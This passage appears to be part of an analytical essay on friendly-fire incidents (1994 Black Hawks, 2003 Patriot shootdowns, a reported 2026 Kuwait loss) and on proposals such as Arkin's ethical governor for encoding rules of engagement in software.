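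On 14 April the pilots talked to an ordinary controller and did not report to the command officer. The officer knew about the interception and was wondering whether the Iraqis had set a trap. He took the pilots' silence to mean that they had not yet committed to an attack, which he later testified was why he did not intervene. He was surprised by how fast they acted. The board thought the pilots had reason to believe he was listening, so they could have taken his silence as consent. GAO did not claim that a direct call would have saved the helicopters.

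Some of the operation's officials blamed the pilots' haste on rivalry with F-16 crews, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown by fighters. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. These officials had an interest in blaming the pilots, since the accident board traced the chain of errors back to their headquarters. But the F-15 squadron's operations officer also thought the pilots had acted too hastily.

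The fighter pilots had ample time to make another pass and question the AWACS before the helicopters could leave the zone. The first helicopter fell about 46 nautical miles north of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge, and would have needed 21 minutes to get there flying due south at 130 knots. The official who supervised the day's flying from the ground said that the fighters could even have gone back to Turkey to refuel and still caught the helicopters in the zone, but that looks optimistic.

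### The visual passes

The lead pilot feared ground fire, enemy aircraft and a collision with the terrain, so he stayed high for as long as he could. A separate rule required fighters to stay at least 10,000 feet above the ground, and he had to break it to get a close look. He passed the helicopters at about 450 knots, 500 feet above them and 1,000 feet to one side. He told GAO that his look lasted three to four seconds. The wingman stayed farther away and looked for two to three seconds.

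The speed of the aircraft did not determine these times, as it would have in a head-on fight. The lead pilot was overtaking the helicopters at about 320 knots, or 165 metres per second. If he had been able to watch them from 3 km away until he drew level, he would have had 18 seconds. Flying at 250 knots would have given him about 49 seconds, but he would have been low and slow where someone on the ground might shoot at him.

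The Black Hawks had external fuel tanks on short wings, and a Hind carries weapons on similar wings. The pilots said they did not recognise the difference. The Black Hawks had American flags painted on the tanks, doors, nose and belly, but the board concluded that the pilots were unlikely to see any markings at the speeds, heights and distances of their passes.

The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag either. He told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, and he acknowledged that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian. During the visual pass, he had misidentified the type of helicopter and had not established its nationality.

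The leader then asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman, who was also the squadron commander, replied "Tally two". The accident board thought the leader could reasonably take this as confirmation. The wingman said it meant only that he saw two helicopters. A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman concluded that the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The charges were dropped.

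The pilots had carried out the visible steps of the rule. They had interrogated the contact, flown past it, named an aircraft type and exchanged a call that sounded like a second opinion. A checklist that recorded only whether each step was taken would have shown one fault, the missing report to the command officer.

### Expectation and the second opinion

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, argues that the pilots saw something ambiguous and interpreted it in line with strong expectations. The interrogations had failed, the controller had not mentioned any helicopters, and the pilots believed that no friendly aircraft should be there.

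A mistaken expectation gives a pilot the wrong prior odds and can also change what he reports seeing. Suppose an observer with no expectation would say "Hind" for 90 per cent of Hinds and 5 per cent of Black Hawks with external tanks. His report would multiply the odds that the helicopter is a Hind by 18. If an observer who expects a Hind says "Hind" for 98 per cent of Hinds and half of those Black Hawks, his report multiplies the odds by only about 2. Using a factor of 18 for his report would count the expectation twice, once in the prior odds and again in the report.

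The wingman's look had the same problem, because he had already heard the leader say "Tally two Hinds". His report would have been much more useful if he had been asked to describe the helicopters before hearing that.

Snook also describes "practical drift", in which people in separate units gradually replace the written rules with habits that suit their own work. Each habit does little harm until the units come together on an unusual day and each unit assumes the others are following the written rules. The Black Hawk pilots' habitual use of the wrong Mode I code fits this account well.

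The Air Force's special task force took a narrower view, concluding that the incident did not indicate a larger Air Force problem. It faulted the AWACS crew for giving the pilots an inaccurate picture and the pilots for misidentifying the target. When the Pentagon released the accident report, it likewise blamed avoidable human error, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Report Blames Human Error in Copter Tragedy* (1994) recounts, but it ordered sweeping changes to flight procedures.

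The evidence favours Snook's wider explanation, because several safeguards failed for the same reason. Air Force planners had never properly integrated the Army helicopters into the operation, so the schedule lacked their times, their radios were on another frequency, their Mode I code was wrong and the AWACS crew did not feel responsible for controlling them. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in 10,000, but if one cause disables all four, they give almost no more protection than a single safeguard.

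Commanders began to fix these problems the next day. They put the helicopters' flight times on the schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV check before any aircraft entered the zone. They also restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters and had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades.

### Kuwait, March 2026

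Three US Air Force F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on the third day of the American war against Iran, at 7:03 a.m. on 2 March (11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington). US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributes the losses in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

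The statement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by EurAsian Times, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es, citing a US official for the number of missiles and three people familiar with initial reports for the Kuwaiti jet's role. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found the account plausible but could not confirm it independently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own unnamed sources, who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. Some of these sources may be the same people, so the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems.

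The physical evidence is compatible with an attack by a fighter. One F-15E lost both tail fins and appeared to burn at the rear, damage that Air Data News considers consistent with a missile hit from behind. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. If he is right, the Kuwaiti pilot was probably fairly close behind the aircraft, in daylight, and might have been able to recognise them. But this is an inference from video and the crews' survival, neither of which shows what the pilot could see.

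Much less is known about identification. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft carry IFF, so the main puzzle is why it did not prevent the attack. Public accounts do not establish whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot interrogated them, what his controllers told him, or whether the two air forces had loaded compatible codes that morning. They also do not describe any data link, a radio network over which aircraft automatically share their positions and tracks. A working link with the Kuwaiti jet could have marked the F-15Es as friendly even if IFF had failed.

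The Kuwaiti pilot's rules of engagement are not public either. The former American pilot said that the usual procedure is to interrogate the aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes back, to identify it visually. He added that a silent transponder does not justify an attack without some sign of hostile intent. This would be correct under "weapons tight" but not under "weapons free", and no public source establishes which setting Kuwait was using.

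No official findings had become public by late September. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, an article on a Brazilian aviation site, cites Congressional Research Service figures that attribute three of the campaign's four F-15E losses to friendly fire. He notes that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

*Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that unnamed people familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter shot down the F-16 lost on 4 December 2026. This account is preliminary, and CENTCOM says only that the cause is under investigation.

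### A presumption of hostility

The 1994 pilots expected an enemy because they believed no friendly aircraft should be in the area. Over Kuwait, the error more likely arose because enemy aircraft were present. One official quoted by The Aviationist said that several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before the shootdown. The previous day, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. Both events would make a pilot more likely to fire, since they raise the probability that an unknown track is hostile and make letting it pass seem more dangerous.

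But the presence of drones is weak evidence that a jet is Iranian. By 3 March about 200 fighters had taken part in the American operation, so most jets near Kuwait were probably friendly. Suppose the tracks over Kuwait are 20 drones, one Iranian jet and 40 friendly jets, and that IFF silence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 20, as in the earlier illustration. If the pilot knows only that a track is silent, the odds that it is hostile are 21/40 × 20, or about 10 to 1. If he also knows that it is a jet, the odds are 1/40 × 20, or 1 to 2, so it is more likely friendly. A drone is usually much slower than an F-15E, so radar could have helped him tell them apart. It is not known whether he treated the drones as evidence that a jet was hostile.

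A single mistake can also destroy several aircraft. In 1994 the wingman fired at the other helicopter relying on the leader's identification. If one Kuwaiti pilot did fire all three missiles, he may have misjudged the formation once and acted on that judgement three times. Software could require a new identification for each target, but if it misidentified one aircraft, it would probably misidentify similar aircraft flying alongside it. The requirement would mainly give someone more time to stop the attack.

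### What an encoded rule would have changed

The 1994 record is detailed enough to test an encoded rule against each error.

| Error in 1994 | Possible software check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots did not report to the command officer | Block the shot until he sends a release | Stops the shot, unless he releases it by mistake |
| The lead pilot dismissed a one-second Mode IV reply | Store any valid friendly reply and block the shot until someone resolves it | Stops the shot if the reply was real |
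| Nobody established the helicopters' nationality | Require evidence of nationality as well as type | Stops the shot, unless the pilot enters his assumption |
| The wingman's "Tally two" passed for a confirmation | Accept only an explicit statement of type | Stops the shot, unless he repeats the leader's mistake |
| The lead pilot mistook a Black Hawk for a Hind | Accept the type that the pilot enters | Repeats the error |
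| The schedule gave no times for the helicopters | Check the schedule for friendly flights | Repeats the error if a blank counts as "none" |

Most of the useful checks deal with missing information. People on the radio took silence as agreement, but software can be written to treat it as a refusal. A wrong refusal would have done little harm that morning, because the helicopters posed no threat and the fighters could have followed them for several more minutes.

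The checks would have helped less with false information. Image-recognition software with a camera might have helped if its makers had trained it on Black Hawks with external tanks. Otherwise it could have made the same mistake as the pilots, with more apparent confidence. If the software had also received the pilot's expectation as an input, its identification would not have been independent of his.

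A better connection to the AWACS might have helped more than any new rule. For about two minutes, the AWACS received steady friendly replies from the place where the fighters had reported an unknown contact. A computer that compared the two positions could have warned the F-15s. It would also have needed to store the match, because in the last two minutes the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the AWACS screens for the crew to tell them apart.

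Whether encoded rules would have prevented the Kuwait shootdowns depends on facts that nobody has published. If the pilot never interrogated the F-15Es, software that required an interrogation before launch could have stopped him. If he did and got no reply because the codes did not match or the transponders were off, software that treated a missing reply as proof of an enemy would also have fired. If a controller on the ground had declared the three aircraft hostile, even a rule like the coalition's in 1991 would have allowed him to fire.

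## Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. A Patriot battery is a truck-mounted unit with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Both times, the battery's computer classified the radar track as an enemy missile before the crew assessed it. The full American investigations remain secret, but the published British and American findings make these the best-documented cases of encoded classification and engagement rules in combat.

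### How a battery decided to fire

A Patriot computer classifies a track by comparing the radar's measurements with stored criteria for each type of target. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British Board of Inquiry, says the system recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the measurements.

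The batteries' task in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which Iraqi forces could launch from the ground at troops and bases. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signal. The computer's label for a track therefore largely determined which rule applied. A crew had no task that called for firing on an aircraft, but it could fire in self-defence if the computer labelled the same track an anti-radiation missile.

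Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the crew's next step depended on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Radar tracks are more ambiguous at lower altitudes, and his early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step.

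The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in the Patriot, though the evidence for its success was disputed. The Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. The physicist Theodore Postol studied video of 28 of those cases and found no destroyed warhead, and the Army later cut its claim to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

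Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. The US Navy's Aegis combat system lets a ship's officers set finer rules before a fight by writing "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a track's speed, height, course, range and IFF reply. A statement might tell the computer to engage any track that approaches from the north, faster than 500 knots, below 1,000 feet and without answering IFF. Other statements only raise an alarm or assign an identity, and the captain decides which ones are active. A commander can fit the rules to the local threat while there is time to think, but a friendly jet with a dead transponder could still meet every condition in the example. Janes reports that an Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea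 on 22 December 2024. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this and a near miss to many problems, some systemic, after Houthi drones and cruise missiles arrived earlier than the crew expected.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. As it began its descent, at almost 18,000 feet, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen marked it as a missile coming straight at them. The crew interrogated the track by IFF, received no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

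According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the criteria were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The investigators also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The crew did not know of the fault because some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Loading them would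 have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

The computer had classified the track as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, so the crew's IFF check added little. Treating the classification and the missing reply as separate reasons to fire would count the same transponder failure twice.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes, but that interval runs from the classification to the aircraft's destruction and so includes the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting must have seemed very dangerous.

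To justify firing, even in self-defence, a crew that valued a friendly aircrew's lives as much as its own would have needed better than even odds that the track was hostile. The odds were in fact very low, because aircraft usually launch anti-radiation missiles and, according to the Los Angeles Times, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. But on the war's third night, the crew could not have known that the Iraqi air force would stay on the ground.

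The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery that had voice and data links to it. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF, and the missing links may have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. The crew still had permission to fire in self-defence, even without most of the usual outside checks.

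CENTCOM's investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British investigators agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but thought the rules were not robust enough. Stricter obedience would not have saved the Tornado, because the rule allowed the crew to fire on a track with a particular label and the Tornado had been given that label by mistake.

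The Tornado's crew had also followed their rules, flying the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, but the planners had not accounted for the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. A separate procedure covered aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that disabled the battery but injured no soldiers. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the Air Force maintained that he did not know the radar was American. The Defense Science Board also reported that he mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

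Like the crew that had shot down the Tornado, the pilot had a sensor warning of an attack, little time and no sign that the source was friendly. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing.

The Tornado's loss had also made pilots afraid of Patriot. Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who said that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis" and noted that the destroyed radar could no longer target pilots. Such fear makes a pilot more likely to attack a radar before identifying it. It also gave the batteries some reason to worry about anti-radiation missiles, in this case from friendly aircraft.

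### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left Patriot computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery's permission state, the actions its software may carry out without new human input, then depended on both settings.

| Operating mode | Launchers | Response to a track classified as a ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
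| Semi-automatic | Ready | Waits for an operator to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | Standby | Cannot fire until someone readies a launcher |
| Automatic | Ready | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives CENTCOM's account. The battalion's command centre accepted the report and designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the same track and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

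Hawley gives a different account of that order, in which nobody decided to shoot. The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command centre, said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot. But he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation, describes the same order and the same automatic launch. Some of Riggs's sources are unnamed, but Hawley read investigation documents and interviewed people with knowledge of the case, and their version is more convincing because the two accounts agree. CENTCOM may have described the effect of the director's order rather than its wording.

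The accounts also differ on what the computer had detected. According to CENTCOM, operators mistook the jet for a missile, and Hawley gave the same account in 2007. In 2017 he attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, searched with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. If so, a correct IFF reply from the jet might not have prevented the launch, because the false track was a separate object on the screen. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could hardly reconstruct the events with certainty.

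An operator could have checked whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The Army had also had warnings. An internal report records that a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's team was in a battalion operations centre in Kuwait when the soldiers' screens showed an incoming missile. A contractor burst in and shouted, "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18.

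Patriot crews held their fire in two other incidents. On the night White died, the system at a battery about 100 miles farther south reclassified another F/A-18 from his flight as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and examined the flight data first. The next day, officers at Echo Battery, which had fired on White, saw fifteen missile tracks at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system. Army sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

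Echo Battery had lost its communications link, the battery that shot down the Tornado had lost most of its communications, and the rules allowed both to fire. The clearest difference was that Echo's officers had just seen the computer make a fatal mistake. But if even one of the fifteen tracks had been a real missile, their distrust of the computer could have led to many deaths.

### Weighing the explanations

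Both shootdowns began with faulty information. The computer received no IFF reply from the Tornado. In the other shootdown, it displayed a missile at or near the position of White's jet. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war and in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board also found that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis could not reliably share and match their tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", even when its equipment had arrived.

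Such faults were likely to occur sooner or later, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, or one for about every 4,600 sorties. If a computer had mislabelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or one in about 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18 per cent of the eleven American engagements.

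The number of batteries created more opportunities for error, though it does not explain why a crew would act on one. The Defense Science Board estimated that the Patriot units, about 60 in all, had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Halving the number of batteries might have roughly halved the opportunities for error, but it would also have left some troops without cover against Iraqi missiles, which commanders feared would carry chemical warheads.

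*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) attributes the crews' actions to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it badly and accept its recommendations uncritically. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the operators' training never included this information.

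Overtrust fits the Tornado case well. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Whether the launch was manual or automatic would have mattered little if the crew accepted whatever label the computer gave.

That explanation fits the F/A-18 case less well. The tactical director believed the missile was real, but he meant to hold fire while the launchers were made ready. His mistake was to lose track of the permission state, and so of what the software would do after his order. A more sceptical officer could have made the same mistake. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after launch, but Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight, and CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

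Poor training contributed to both errors. Army investigators criticised the crews' instruction for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Operators who know only the drill cannot tell when a track does not fit the drill, and those who rarely intervene get little practice at it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

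Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. But the British investigators and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. The Board considered the largely automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

That mismatch is the best single explanation because it accounts for the broad criteria, the training and the reliance on automatic mode. Even with better training, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had no working IFF signal, a misleading label and a minute to decide. Coyle argued that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. A rule requiring the battalion's approval might have saved the Tornado, but it could also have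 prevented an isolated battery from stopping a real missile in time. Criteria fitted to Iraq's weapons would have reduced the risk to friendly aircraft with little loss of protection, if the intelligence on those weapons was right.

### What the changes cost

The automation also worked against real missiles, so any new restriction risked letting one through. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions in nine engagements and a probable ninth. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land.

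After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The rule was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition during the main campaign. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

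The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly approve each engagement. This gives commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003 without the drawbacks of keeping launchers on standby.

Requiring an operator to approve each shot limits how many missiles a battery can engage. If the operator needs ten seconds to check a track's flight data and approve a shot, and the battery has one minute to fire, the operator can deal with six tracks. At that rate, if all fifteen tracks on Echo Battery's screen had been real missiles, nine would have got through. In automatic mode, with enough ready launchers, the battery could have fired at all fifteen, but it would also have fired at any friendly aircraft among them. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against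 such a mass attack and warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed.

Training changed less than the equipment. Crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors occurred when operational tests did not follow the script.

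According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. Both measures apply to the aircraft, so they do not delay a battery's shot at a real missile.

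## Proposals to write rules of engagement as software

Patriot's engagement rules were built into its classification criteria and mode switch. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed writing rules of engagement as logical statements that a program would check before every attack. In 2009 he and two colleagues described a prototype, funded by the US Army Research Office. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

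The governor sits between the weapons and the separate software that proposes attacks. It can approve a proposed attack, block it, or change the weapon or release point, but it does not choose targets.

### How the governor tests an attack

Arkin's team stored each rule as a record with a type, an origin, an on/off flag, descriptions for human readers and a logical expression. Every rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The expression for the ban on attacking cultural property, for example, is

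*target identified* and *target near a cultural landmark*

The ban applies if both parts are true. Rules from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without "two-key" permission. Rules for one mission go into a short-term memory. The design allows for deontic logic, which Arkin described to Robohub as "a logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions" and just one approach to the problem. The prototype used ordinary true-or-false logic.

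The test runs in this order:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into statements, such as "target is within the kill zone".
3. The target's identification must reach a certainty threshold that someone set before the mission.
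4. If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
5. If no obligation calls for force, the governor also blocks the attack.
6. The governor looks for a weapon and release point that would cause acceptable collateral harm. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

With *A* for authority and need, *T* for an identified target, *P* for each prohibition, *O* for each obligation and *W* for an acceptable weapon and release point, the test is

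fire only if *A* and *T* and not (*P*₁ or *P*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *W*

Even when "weapons free" permitted firing, the governor would hold fire unless a commander had also written an order to engage.

In the last step, the program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point that would destroy the target. It discards any point that breaks a prohibition and, of the rest, keeps the one with the least estimated harm. It then checks that harm against a limit that rises with the target's military necessity, from no collateral damage at a rating of 1 to low damage at 2, medium at 3 or 4, and high at 5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the program tries a less effective weapon. Arkin's team made up these limits for the demonstration.

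A separate component, the responsibility advisor, lets the operator stop an attack with a "negative override", according to Communications of the ACM. The flag on each rule can also record an override. An operator who switched off a prohibition could allow an attack that the governor had blocked, so the system's strictness depends on who may switch prohibitions off.

Arkin also argues that a robot need not fire to save itself and should put civilian lives above its own survival. On this view, an uncrewed aircraft would not fire in its own defence, but the question of when it should fire to protect people remains open.

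### Two simulated attacks

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. They programmed the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. In another it found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south.

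| Test | Funeral | Convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target an identified enemy in a kill zone? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a prohibition apply? | Yes, the cemetery is a cultural landmark | No |
| Does an obligation call for force? | Not reached | Yes, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" |
| Is there an acceptable weapon and release point? | Not reached | Yes, for a GBU-12 |
| Result | Blocked | Approved |

For the convoy, the governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital. It then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It accepted that risk because someone had given the mission a military necessity rating of 2 before the flight. With a rating of 1, it would have rejected the bomb and tried a Hellfire, which in the team's made-up data destroys such a convoy only one time in five.

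The governor checked whether the buildings lay within 500 feet, the bomb's structural damage radius, but the same data put civilians at risk out to 2,000 feet. A hospital could therefore pass the test while people outside the building were in danger. The program counted expected civilian casualties separately, but only tried to keep the number low.

These demonstrations showed that the program could apply its rules to the statements it received, but not that a real drone could produce those statements, because the simulation supplied a correctly identified enemy. The team called accurate identification despite the fog of war a "major assumption" of the research. They described only two scenarios in detail, both with targets on the ground, and gave no error rates or comparison with human crews.

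### When a condition is unknown

In combat, many of the statements in such a test can't be confirmed as true or false. Software can handle this by adding "unknown" as a third value. If one condition in an "and" rule is false, the result is false whatever the others are. If one is unknown and the rest are true, the result is unknown, and the designer has to decide what the software does next.

Treating every unknown as false is unsafe. In an obligation it makes the software hold fire, but in a prohibition it can allow an attack. If no map shows a hospital, "target near a hospital" counts as false, so the prohibition does not apply and the attack goes ahead. Software that refuses by default must therefore treat an unknown as false in an obligation and as true in a prohibition. The 1994 flight schedule listed no times for the Black Hawks, which made it easy for human pilots to make the same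 mistake of treating an unknown as false.

Suppose an uncrewed jet's rules allow it to fire only if a controller has declared the target hostile and no friendly aircraft is within 10 nautical miles of the target. The jet receives both facts over a data link. In the last message, the target is listed as hostile and the nearest friendly aircraft is 30 nautical miles from it. The link then drops, but the jet's own radar continues to track the target.

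The last report on friendly aircraft remains reliable for a time that the software can calculate. Let *d* be the friendly aircraft's last reported distance from the target, *r* the distance the rule requires and *v* the fastest speed at which the two could approach each other. The friendly aircraft cannot come too close before

*t* = (*d* − *r*) / *v*

If each can fly at 480 knots, they approach each other at up to 16 nautical miles a minute, and *t* is 20/16 minutes, or 75 seconds. If the jet's missile needs 20 seconds to reach the target, the jet must fire within 55 seconds of losing the link.

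| Response to the missing data | 30 seconds after the link drops | Three minutes after | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Hold | Hold | The enemy escapes or attacks |
| Keep the last value | Fire | Fire | A friendly aircraft is now close to the target |
| Keep the last value until it expires | Fire | Hold | The last report missed a friendly aircraft |
| Ask a human over the lost link | No answer | No answer | The software still needs another response |
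| Ask a human over a second radio | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | The human guesses or replies too late |

Refusing to fire by default protects friendly aircraft best, but it lets an enemy who can jam the link stop the jet from firing. Keeping the last value indefinitely lets the jet keep fighting, but the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft grows with every minute. Asking a human helps only if the jet can reach someone who has information it lacks, such as a controller with a working radar picture.

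An expiry time is the best compromise for this rule, but other conditions need different limits. The hostile declaration should last only as long as the radar tracks the same aircraft without a break, since Cadillac's crew in 1972 changed targets without realising. Evidence that a target is friendly should last longer than evidence that it is hostile, because wrongly treating a target as friendly means a missed shot rather than the loss of a friendly aircraft. Arkin's team suggested another response to uncertainty, manoeuvring for a better look, but in air combat this brings back the main drawback of visual identification.

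### Advance control directives

Of the main later designs, only one comes with test results, a framework that uses language models. The other two are proposals on paper.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will act out of contact with people or too fast for them to intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can state in advance which treatments they would refuse, in case they later become unable to decide.

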